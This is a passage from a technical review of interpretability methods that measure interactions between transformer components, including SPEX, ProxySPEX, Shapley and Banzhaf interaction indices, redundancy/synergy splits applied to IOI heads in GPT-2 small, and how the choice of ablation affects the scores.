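Testing these features one at a time would predict their combinations poorly, so pair terms have clear practical value here. The gain is less reliable within individual subjects. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but it fell in economics, engineering, law and mathematics, and in law the unexplained variance grew from 0.77 to 0.93. Each subject has only 100 questions, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by a full percentage point. These jumps probably create irregular effects that pair terms cannot capture, and averaging over 1,400 questions smooths them out. The fitting and test combinations used the same questions, so the result applies to new combinations of features but may not hold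 for new questions.

### Fourier terms and SPEX

With 16 features, an analyst can fit every pair. With hundreds of parts and larger interactions, the number of candidate terms becomes unmanageable, so some methods assume that only a few terms matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make this assumption about the Fourier coefficients of the value function. For n parts, the coefficient of a set T is

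F(T) = the sum, over all subsets S, of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × v(S) / 2^n.

The term for T equals F(T) when an even number of T's members are intact and −F(T) when an odd number are. The terms for all sets T add up to v exactly. Apart from sign, the values F(T) are the coefficients of functional ANOVA when each part is intact half the time, so the pair of heads A and B in the earlier example has a coefficient of 1/4.

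SPEX uses masks that sort the coefficients into groups, and it computes the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks then flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its set, and an error-correcting code lets SPEX decode the pattern despite noise. The method can handle about 1,000 inputs, such as the words of a prompt. Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if the model has no sparse structure.

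Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to measurement error than Möbius coefficients, which is a practical reason to prefer them. Suppose each measured output has an independent error of size σ. The Möbius coefficient for a set of ten heads adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so its error is about 32σ. A Fourier coefficient averages the same outputs, so its error is about σ/32. This is a good reason to estimate Fourier coefficients and convert them afterwards, but it is not evidence that the model computes anything like a Fourier term.

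### ProxySPEX on attention heads

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by using the fact that when a large interaction matters, its subsets usually matter too. The method fits boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to the outputs for random masks. It then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. At each split, the average of the two branches gives the terms without the component being split on, and half their difference gives the terms with it.

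Butler and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each group. For each group they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads, set the outputs of the other heads to zero, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. They used the fitted coefficients to compute which heads to keep for a given level of pruning, then tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions.

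At every level of pruning tested, ProxySPEX gave more accurate pruned models than either LASSO, a linear method that gives each head its own weight and sets small weights to zero, or the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. This is a more demanding check than fitting held-out masks, because the chosen subsets are unusual and the questions are new. But with 111 questions, one answer changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence.

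*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early layers were mostly linear and that the share of the variance due to interactions grew with depth, especially for heads in the same layer. Most of the interaction in later layers was between heads of the same layer, even though only about a third of the pairs in each group share a layer.

Two of the researchers' choices could contribute to these interactions. When they removed heads from a layer, they compensated by scaling up the remaining ones by 32 divided by the number kept, so each head's contribution depends on how many others in its layer are intact. For a linear readout of one layer, this scaling alone would put about 3% of the variance into within-layer interactions. They also measured accuracy, which can make additive heads appear to interact, as recording only the preferred name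 did. Neither choice is specific to the late layers, so the growth of interactions with depth probably reflects something in the model. Repeating the experiment with logits and without the scaling would show how much these two choices contribute.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend for SAE features. In eight of nine comparisons, the additivity residual was smaller in the latest layer they sampled than in the earliest. The rotated parts showed the same decline in eight of nine, so part of it comes from having fewer layers left to make the response nonlinear. The two findings are compatible, since Ma and colleagues studied features within a single activation and measured effects in logits, while the other finding concerns whole heads and accuracy. But they mean that interactions between transformer components do not always grow with depth.

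Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method can estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them back. Across 54 datasets, it came closer to the true scores than ProxySPEX did. The correction helps most for small numbers of parts, and for larger interactions it can add more noise than it removes. A surrogate good enough for choosing which heads to prune may still get a particular pair's score wrong.

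### Simplicity depends on the basis

Having few terms is an unstable criterion for choosing a decomposition because the number of terms depends on how the analyst writes the function. Two examples are a three-way AND, which outputs 1 if all three heads are intact and 0 otherwise, and a three-way parity, which outputs +1 if an even number of heads are intact and −1 if an odd number are.

| Coefficient for | AND, Möbius | AND, Fourier | Parity, Möbius | Parity, Fourier |
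|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Each single head | 0 | −1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| Each pair | 0 | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| All three heads | 1 | −1/8 | −8 | 1 |

The AND has one Möbius coefficient and eight Fourier coefficients, while the parity has eight Möbius coefficients and one Fourier coefficient. Judged by the number of terms, the AND is simple in the Möbius basis and the parity is simple in the Fourier basis. The choice of basis also affects what a search can find. Boosted trees, which add one split at a time, easily find the AND because it has a Fourier coefficient for every smaller set of inputs, but the parity gives them no useful first split. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, tree models did poorly on functions made only of five-way parities.

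Switching between the Möbius and Fourier bases does not change the maximum order of interaction, since any function built from terms of up to two heads in one basis can be rewritten with terms of up to two heads in the other. Ma and colleagues confirmed this on 2,700 prompts, where least-squares fits of the same order gave the same predictions in both bases to within 2 × 10⁻¹². So the finding that pairs predict better than single features does not depend on the basis. The individual scores do depend on it. Heads A and B have a Möbius coefficient of 2 and a Fourier coefficient of 1/4, though each complete set of coefficients rebuilds the outputs perfectly. An analyst can use predictions to choose between sets of parts or to show that triples are needed, but not to choose between two scores for the same pair when both belong to decompositions that make the same predictions.

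### Prediction depends on the masks

A prediction score is always an average over some distribution of masks. SPEX, ProxySPEX and the main experiments of Ma and colleagues all keep each part half the time. The choice of distribution can change how simple a function looks. For the three-way AND, single heads and pairs leave the following shares of variance unexplained.

| Probability that each head is intact | Left by single heads | Left by single heads and pairs |
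|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.4% |

For a three-way OR, the rows for 0.1 and 0.9 swap. If one way of dividing an activation produced parts that work like an AND and another produced parts that work like an OR, the AND parts would rank higher under light ablation and the OR parts under heavy ablation. The ranking of decompositions then depends on both the model and the class of experiments.

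When Ma and colleagues kept each feature with probability 0.75, pair terms still improved the ranking in all nine settings they tried. They compared learned features with rotated ones only at 0.5, so they did not test whether the learned features keep their advantage under lighter ablation.

One safeguard is to test whether a decomposition fitted to one kind of intervention predicts the result of another. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. By masking words, SPEX found a strong four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", while scores for single words pointed mainly to "trolley". Butler and colleagues later reported that replacing only "trolley" with a synonym,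 instead of masking it, made little difference, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. The interaction had predicted the effect of an edit that was not in the data used to find it. A comparison with edits to four other words would make the case stronger, since changing more of a familiar puzzle may be enough to stop a model from giving the familiar answer.

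## Whether the indices disagree once the experiment is fixed

Two analysts who agree on the parts, the baseline and the output measure, and who measure every subset of components without error, will have the same value function v and the same pair difference in every context. They can still report different scores for a pair if they use different indices, because each index weights the contexts differently. The common indices all average the same curve, so whether they disagree depends on the shape of that curve.

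### One curve behind every index

As before, D(p) is the average pair difference of components i and j when every other component is intact with probability p, independently. A set S that contains the pair contributes its Möbius coefficient a(S) to the pair difference only when its other |S| − 2 members are all intact, which has probability p^(|S| − 2). So

D(p) = the sum, over all sets S containing i and j, of a(S) × p^(|S| − 2).

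Game theorists know D(p) as the weighted Banzhaf interaction index. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) shows that, among all approximations built from single components and pairs, the one that best predicts v under these random masks has the same average pair difference as v.

The pair's Möbius coefficient is D(0), its Banzhaf interaction index is D(1/2), and the pair difference in the full model is D(1).

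Other indices average D over p. We can find their weights by giving each component an arrival time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the order of arrival is the random ordering described earlier. By time p, each of the other components has arrived with probability p, so the expected pair difference at time p is D(p).

- The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one item with one arrival time, so all values of p count equally. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves this by integrating D(p) from 0 to 1.
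- Shapley-Taylor with a maximum order of two measures the pair difference when the first of the two members arrives. Early times are more likely, and the weight is 2(1 − p).
- Faith-Shap with a maximum order of two has the weight 6p(1 − p), as Tsai and colleagues show. This is how the middle one of three random arrival times is distributed.
- The chaining index, which gave each pair in the three-way AND a score of 2/3, uses the later of the two arrival times, with weight 2p.

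Multiplying each weight by p^(|S| − 2) and integrating gives the share of a larger set's Möbius coefficient that each pair inside it receives.

| Pair score | Weight on p | Share of a triple | Share of a four-way set | Share of a ten-way set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | all at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − p) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 |
| Banzhaf | all at 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| Faith-Shap | 6p(1 − p) | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 |
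| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Chaining | 2p | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Full model | all at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ten-way interaction has more weight in a pair's score under Shapley-Taylor than under Banzhaf, but a three-way interaction has less. The ten-way interaction has more because Shapley-Taylor gives some weight to nearly intact models, where all eight other members are likely to be present, while Banzhaf leaves each of them out half the time.

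Thies and colleagues describe the general class these scores belong to, in which each index is a weighted average of pair differences and the weights depend only on the size of the context. According to Tsai and colleagues, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that every such index averages D(p) over some probability distribution of p. Once v is fixed, choosing an index from this class therefore means choosing how heavily to ablate the rest of the model while testing the pair.

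### A game in which the scores have different signs

Suppose three heads A, B and C produce these outputs: 0 with no heads or with C alone, 1 with A alone, with B alone or with any two heads, and 3 with all three. Without C, the pair difference of A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, as in an OR pair. With C intact, it is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = +1. The pair's Möbius coefficient is −1 and the triple's is +2, so

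D(p) = −1 + 2p.

| Pair score | Value for A and B |
|---|---|
| Möbius | −1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | −1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | 0 |
| Full model | +1 |

Analysts using the same eight measurements can report redundancy, synergy or no interaction without making an error. The zeros are the most misleading scores in the table, because A and B interact in both contexts and the two effects cancel in the average.

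D is a straight line in this game, so its average equals its value at the average p. The average p is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor, 1/2 for Banzhaf, Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap, and 2/3 for the chaining index, which scores the pair +1/3. D is also a straight line in any game where no interaction involves more than three components. Banzhaf, Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap then give a pair the same score, so arguments about which of the three has the best axioms don't affect that score.

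With larger interactions, even these three can differ in sign. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, each of 11 family members decides whether to manage a wind turbine. One member alone earns 3, because the family already owns a turbine. A group of m ≥ 2 members earns 2m − 2 ln(m + 1), because turbines are cheaper to build in bulk. The pair difference is about −4.2 when no one else takes part and +2.6 when one other member does. With two or more others, it is positive but at most 0.13.

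| Index | Pair score | Weight on the context with nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | −0.29 | 18% |
| Shapley interaction | −0.12 | 10% |
| Faith-Shap | +0.07 | 4.5% |
| Banzhaf interaction | +0.09 | 0.2% |

A single context out of 512 makes two of the scores negative. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive score, since the savings grow with the group. They say that only the Banzhaf-type indices give one, but in their own results Faith-Shap does too. Someone advising the first two members to sign up would still need to know about the −4.2.

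### Two tests for agreement

An analyst can often show that the choice of index does not matter for a particular pair, using one of two tests.

The first test is whether any larger interaction contains the pair. If a(S) is zero for every larger set S that includes i and j, only the pair's own coefficient remains in the formula for D(p), so D is constant. Every index in the class averages this constant with weights that sum to 1, so they all equal a({i, j}). This extends the agreement described earlier for n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap to Shapley interaction, Banzhaf and the full-model score. The test applies to each pair separately, so large interactions that don't include both i and j don't affect the result.

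The second test is whether the pair difference has the same sign in every context. If it does, every average with non-negative weights has that sign too, so the indices can differ in the size of an interaction but not in its sign. For the indices in the table, it is enough that D(p) keeps one sign for all p between 0 and 1, even if the pair difference has the opposite sign in some contexts.

Eight model evaluations give a quick check of the first condition: four for the pair with everything else ablated, and four with everything else intact. If D(0) and D(1) differ, some larger interaction involves the pair and the indices can disagree. If they are equal, larger interactions may still exist but cancel out. For example, if the triple formed with head C has a coefficient of +1 and the one formed with head E has −1, then D(p) is constant and all the indices agree, although C raises the pair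 difference and E lowers it. Agreement between the indices therefore does not show that the interaction is the same in every context.

Once an analyst has a good approximation of v, comparing indices takes almost no extra computation. Butler and colleagues list formulas that convert one set of Fourier coefficients into the common indices, and Thies and colleagues compute up to ten indices directly from one fitted tree model. If the indices give a pair scores with different signs, the pair's interaction depends on the context. Readers would miss this if a paper reported only one index.

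### The parity theorem

Aghilar and colleagues argue that changing the index cannot solve the problem, because any single signed number mixes up different kinds of cooperation. Their main theorem concerns three-way parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. To remove an input, they replace it with a fair coin flip. The average output is then 1/2 unless all three inputs are present, because one random input makes the parity random. With all three present, the output is the true parity, 0 or 1. The triple therefore has a Möbius coefficient of +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the inputs, and every pair has a coefficient of 0.

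By the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero when the effect is purely three-way, and so erase the interaction. The Shapley interaction index instead gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4, which makes the effect look like three pairwise ones.

The zeros are correct only if the maximum order is three. Here D(p) is p/2 or −p/2, and the weights for a maximum order of two give the following magnitudes.

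| Index | Pair score, maximum order two | Pair score, maximum order three | Triple score, maximum order three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues' closed formula for Shapley-Taylor confirms the 1/6. For three inputs, the score is 2/3 times the sum of the pair difference without the third input and half the pair difference with it. The first difference is 0 and the second is 1/2 in magnitude, which gives 1/6 in magnitude. The error is in the proof's assumption that both indices compute a pair's score from the pair's own Möbius coefficient alone. At the top order, they also include the coefficients of larger sets.

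With a maximum order of two, Faith-Shap behaves exactly like the Shapley interaction index on this function, though the theorem puts them in opposite groups. With a maximum order of three, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give the triple the full 1/2, so neither loses anything. The example shows only that nobody can recognise a three-way interaction from pair scores alone. Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem covers this minimal function and is not a general impossibility result.

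### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Their alternative gives each component three numbers. It adapts Hi-Fi, a method from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) that splits a feature's predictive power into unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Hi-Fi retrains a model for each set of features, but Aghilar and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and mask parts of it because they want to know what that model uses.

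For each component, they look at how much its presence improves the output in every context.

- The unique part U is the smallest gain in any context.
- The redundant part R is the gain when everything else is absent, minus U.
- The synergistic part S is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when everything else is absent.

The three parts add up to the largest gain. For pairs, S is the largest positive pair difference in any context, and R is the magnitude of the largest negative one. In the game with D(p) = −1 + 2p, the pair A and B has S = 1 and R = 1, so its difference is positive in one context and negative in another, which a score of 0 does not show.

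Measured by squared error, every input of the three-way parity has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2. Each input of a two-way parity has the same profile, because its gain is also 0 alone and 1/2 in its best context. We can therefore tell from these three numbers that an input needs partners, but not how many. Möbius coefficients distinguish the two cases, since the two-way parity has a pair term and the three-way parity has a triple term.

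Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on the parity task. To compare the methods, they added |U| for a feature to |S| and |R| for a pair, then divided the sum by the absolute value of the pair's score under a standard index. The ratio was about 411 for the Shapley interaction index, 412 for Faith-Shap and 320 for Shapley-Taylor. They interpret these ratios as signal that the standard indices don't capture.

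Given the theorem's values of U = 0, R = 0, S = 1/2 and a pair score of 1/4 in magnitude, the ratio for the Shapley interaction index should be only 2. Imperfect training is unlikely to explain a ratio of 411. One possible explanation is that the researchers averaged the signed scores before taking the absolute value. The scores would then cancel, because they are +1/4 on half of the inputs and −1/4 on the other half.

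The comparison also changes both the method and the output measure. The standard indices explain the network's prediction, while U, R and S explain its error. If applied to the reduction in error, the Shapley interaction index would give +1/4 on every input, and nothing would cancel. The large ratios are therefore poor evidence that three numbers per component recover hundreds of times more than one number per pair.

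Aghilar and colleagues ran a more informative test, using a dataset in which the role of each feature was known. It had eight features: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and one feature that contributes by itself. The method's estimates correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for unique contributions and 0.91 for pairwise synergy. For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for features and 0.26 for pairs. The method was therefore unreliable for redundancy in this test, which matters for backup heads.

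### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

Aghilar and colleagues then applied the method to ten heads of the IOI circuit. Their value function was the logit difference averaged over 30 prompts, and they replaced each removed head's output with its average over 30 corrupted reference sentences. They measured all 1,024 subsets and repeated the experiment with five sets of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. Because they measured every subset, sampling of contexts cannot explain any disagreement between indices.

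For single heads, the results are as follows. "Gain alone" is the gain from restoring a head while the other nine are ablated.

| Head | Role | U (smallest gain) | Gain alone | Largest gain | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
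| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

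The sign test also works for single heads, because the Shapley and Banzhaf values average a head's gains over contexts and so lie between its smallest and largest gain. The smallest gain is positive for the six S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads, so every such average is positive for them. The other four heads, which include all three name movers (the heads that write the answer), help in some contexts and hurt in others.

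A likely reason is that name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to steer them away from "John" and may copy the wrong name without that signal. Results from a larger set of 26 heads fit this explanation. Restoring the two negative name movers one at a time raised the logit difference by 1.05 and 1.17, although these heads lower it in the intact model. If heads of both kinds attend more to "John" when S-inhibition is missing, name movers will promote the wrong name and negative name movers will suppress it.

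Aghilar and colleagues emphasise that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 have little effect by themselves but large synergistic parts, so testing one head at a time would miss them. This is true when restoring one head to a model in which the other nine are ablated, but not necessarily when removing one head from an intact model. Removal is the more common experiment, and it can detect heads that have an effect only in combination with others. Aghilar and colleagues also say the U of head 9.6 is strongly negative because it is a backup head, but their table lists it as a name mover.

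### Which IOI pairs depend on the index

Every index in the class averages a pair's differences over contexts, so the pair's score lies between −R and S. No index can therefore give the pair a negative score if R is zero, or a positive score if S is zero. The published numbers are averages over the pairs in each role combination and over the five sets of prompts.

| Role combination | Mean R | Mean S | Number of pairs |
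|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition and induction | 0.003 | 0.383 | 4 |
| S-inhibition and duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.266 | 4 |
| S-inhibition and previous-token | 0.003 | 0.132 | 4 |
| Previous-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.282 | 1 |
| Induction and duplicate-token | 0.226 | 0.000 | 1 |
| S-inhibition with each other | 0.039 | 0.200 | 6 |
| Previous-token and duplicate-token | 0.067 | 0.024 | 1 |
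| Name movers with each other | 0.165 | 0.272 | 3 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 0.166 | 0.203 | 12 |
| Name mover and induction | 0.203 | 0.201 | 3 |
| Name mover and duplicate-token | 0.149 | 0.118 | 3 |
| Name mover and previous-token | 0.086 | 0.071 | 3 |

The choice of index hardly matters for the 14 of 45 pairs in the first five rows. R and S are never negative, so an average of 0.000 means that the value is zero for every pair in the row, up to rounding. Where R averages 0.003 over four pairs, no single pair can have an R above about 0.012. Every index will therefore score S-inhibition heads as synergistic with the heads that detect the repeated name, or give a score very close to zero. Every index will also score the duplicate-token head and the induction head as redundant.

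The results differ for the 24 pairs that include a name mover. In the three combinations where a name mover joins an induction, duplicate-token or previous-token head, the average R even exceeds the average S. For name movers and induction heads, the average score could be anywhere between −0.203 and +0.201, depending on the index. These role averages cannot show whether each pair changes sign between contexts or whether some pairs are always synergistic and others always redundant. In the second case, the indices would agree about the sign of every individual pair. The full set of 1,024 outputs would show which is the case.

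Some of the paper's descriptions conflict with its tables. It predicts that heads with the same role will be mainly redundant and reports that the prediction holds. But in the ten-head results, S exceeds R for both name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). The paper also names heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with S − R = 0.193. If the table is right, another pair must score higher, because the four induction and S-inhibition pairs average 0.380.

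The 26-head extension contains 325 pairs, of which 204 have a larger S and 121 a larger R. Negative name movers and S-inhibition heads have the most negative average S − R reported, −0.877, and the paper describes them as redundant. But the pair difference can be negative without either head substituting for the other, as with heads 10.7 and 8.6 in the earlier example.

The larger study also appears to have missed some extreme contexts. Both studies include the same four S-inhibition heads, and every context in the ten-head study is also available in the 26-head study. If the prompts were the same and every subset was measured, the average S of the six pairs of these heads could not have fallen, but it fell from 0.200 to 0.148. Measuring all 67 million subsets would have taken more than two years at the speed of the first experiment, so the researchers presumably sampled them. A sampled maximum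 can be too small, in which case an index can fall outside the range from −R to S.

### What the three-part split assumes

Separating redundancy from synergy sounds like a way to avoid choosing an index, but the split needs conventions of its own. They are easiest to see with two heads. Suppose the output is 0 with neither head, 2 with A, 1 with B and 5 with both, as in the first example. A split into unique, redundant and synergistic parts should satisfy

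gain from A alone = U_A + R = 2
gain from B alone = U_B + R = 1
gain from both = U_A + U_B + R + S = 5.

These three equations have four unknowns. One solution is R = 0, S = 2, U_A = 2 and U_B = 1. Another is R = 1, S = 3, U_A = 1 and U_B = 0. The measurements fix only the difference S − R, which is the ordinary pair difference of 2. Aghilar and colleagues' rule gives the first solution because two components have only one context, so the pair difference cannot be both positive and negative. In this case the split adds no information to the signed score and the two single-head gains.

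*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) examines the same ambiguity in the version of Hi-Fi that measures information about a target. The paper proves that for two sources, Hi-Fi lies at one end of a range of valid splits, with the smallest redundancy and synergy of any split without negative parts, and the largest unique contributions. At the other end, all the information in the weaker source counts as redundant.

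Their example is an AND gate with two random binary inputs. Each input alone carries 0.311 bits about the output, and both together carry 0.811 bits.

| Split | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Opposite end of the range | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

The information that each input provides alone is either entirely unique or entirely shared, depending on the convention. Van Santen and colleagues consider both extremes defensible here, because the three measured quantities do not show whether the two inputs provide the same 0.311 bits. With three or more sources, redundancy and synergy often cannot be as small as possible for every pair of source groups at once. This was impossible in 21% to 100% of the random three- and four-source distributions they tried, depending on the type. Aghilar and colleagues measure logits or prediction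 error instead of information, so these theorems do not apply directly to their scores, but the equations for two components have the same form.

The reference point is also a convention. Aghilar and colleagues define a single head's R and S relative to its gain when everything else is absent. In an AND pair, that gain is 0 and the largest gain is 1, so the head is purely synergistic. If the reference were the gain in the intact model, which is 1, the same head would have R = 1 and S = 0, and an OR pair would change from redundant to synergistic. As with excess damage, the labels depend on whether the analyst thinks of adding heads or removing them. The baseline matters too, which Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge is part of what their method measures.

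For pairs, S and R are more useful than the single-head split because they do not use a single reference context. They show how far the interaction can move in each direction, which no average can show. However, a context that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs hundreds of times. In the wind turbine example, R is 4.2 because of the one context in which no other player takes part. The measurements alone justify reporting S and R as the range within which every index must fall, but calling them the amounts of synergy and redundancy in the model adds an interpretation.

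The range also becomes harder to measure as the number of components grows, because sampling can miss the extreme contexts. But D(p) is an average, so random contexts give an unbiased estimate of it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Measuring all four outputs of a pair difference in the same context, rather than in four unrelated contexts, reduced the variance for all 45 pairs in the ten-head study, by a median factor of 886. An analyst could therefore estimate D at several values of p, including those that leave the model nearly intact and so resemble normal use, and see whether the sign changes with p.

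## What it means for a component to be absent

Measuring an interaction between transformer components requires switching them off, but they have no off state. An attention head writes a vector to the residual stream on every prompt, so the analyst has to choose a replacement for that vector. The choice can change the size and even the sign of a pair's score, whichever interaction index the analyst uses.

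### Five ways to remove a component

Each common type of ablation answers a different question, and each corresponds to a version of functional ANOVA.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | Question it answers | Functional ANOVA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? | Baseline, at zero |
| Mean | Its average output over reference prompts | What does its variation between prompts contribute? | Baseline, at the average |
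| Resample | Its output on a random other prompt | What happens if it responds to the wrong prompt? | Marginal |
| Counterfactual | Its output on an edited copy of the prompt | What does it contribute by responding to the edited detail? | Baseline, with a new baseline for each prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss | How well can the model do without this component's information about the prompt? | Baseline, at that constant |

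*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows why this matters for IOI. Every IOI sentence must be completed with a name, so a head that signals "a name comes next" has nearly the same output on all of them. Mean ablation preserves that signal and tests only how the model picks the right name, while zero ablation also tests how the model determines that a name comes next.

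No common ablation method corresponds to the conditional version of functional ANOVA. Such a method would replace a component's output with one drawn from prompts on which all the other components behave as they do on the current prompt. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a neuron's value is almost fully determined by the other neurons in its layer. A conditional draw would therefore return nearly the original value and remove almost nothing.

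The match with functional ANOVA is exact only if the intact components keep the outputs they had on the original prompt. In most ablation experiments they do not, because the later layers run again on changed inputs. An "intact" head in these experiments still works normally, but its output may be quite different from before.

### How the baseline can reverse the sign

Suppose the output contains the term β·xi·xj, where xi and xj are the outputs of two parts (single numbers, for simplicity), and let bi and bj be their baselines. The term is βxixj with both parts intact, βxibj with only i, βbixj with only j, and βbibj with neither. The pair difference is

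βxixj − βxibj − βbixj + βbibj = β(xi − bi)(xj − bj).

Fumagalli and colleagues list this expression as the pair term of the baseline version. With β = 1 and x = (2, 3), two baselines give the term opposite signs.

| Baseline | Neither intact | Only i | Only j | Both | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | −2 |

Both rows use the same model and prompt. The sign changes because the second baseline for i, 3, is higher than its actual value, 2, so "removing" i increases its output.

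The sign of this term stays the same as long as each baseline stays on the same side of the actual value. SAE feature activations, for example, are normally nonnegative, so zero is below an active feature's value. But the feature's mean can be above that value if the feature is only weakly active on the prompt, and zero and mean ablation may then give opposite signs. For other smooth functions, the pair difference is the integral of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle between the baselines and the actual values, so a fixed sign also requires that derivative to keep one sign throughout the rectangle.

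This condition is harder to apply to attention heads because they write vectors, and a baseline vector can differ from the actual output in any direction. The simplest case is to move the baseline away from the actual output in a straight line. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for six IOI heads, gradually shifting each head's output from its normal value to its value on a corrupted prompt. Each head's interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance. It was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. This suggests that ablation strength mainly affects the size of these scores, but the experiment did not test baselines in other directions.

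Resample ablation averages the score over many baselines, and the result depends on whether the two absent parts take their values from the same prompt. Suppose the other prompts give (0, 0) and (3, 1) equally often. These baselines give scores of 6 and −2, so drawing both values from the same prompt gives an average of 2. Drawing the values independently adds the combinations (0, 1) and (3, 0), which give scores of 4 and −3, and the average falls to 1.25. Mean ablation, with baseline (1.5, 0.5), also gives 1.25. The difference of 0.75 is the covariance of the two baseline values.

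Averaging over test prompts can hide an interaction. If the reference prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, the average score under mean ablation is β times the covariance of xi and xj. Two components whose outputs are multiplied together but vary independently then score zero on average, although they interact on almost every prompt. Under zero ablation, the average is β times the mean of xi·xj, which may be large.

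### What changes in practice

Miller and colleagues gave the standard demonstration that these choices matter for real heads. They studied faithfulness, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside a circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for the IOI circuit, using mean ablation of whole heads at the token positions the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure and found the following:

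- Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. With edges at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
- Ablating at all token positions lowered the score.
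- Using more reference sentences to compute the averages raised it.

Edges at specified positions most closely match the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, so the score above 100% is the most troubling of these results. Faithfulness is computed from the same measurements as interaction scores, though it is not one itself. The circuit's value with everything else ablated is one entry in v, and any pair difference that uses this entry changes with it.

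The choice can even determine which parts seem to matter. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the output fails. In the formula above, resampling makes xi − bi zero, so every interaction involving that edge is also zero.

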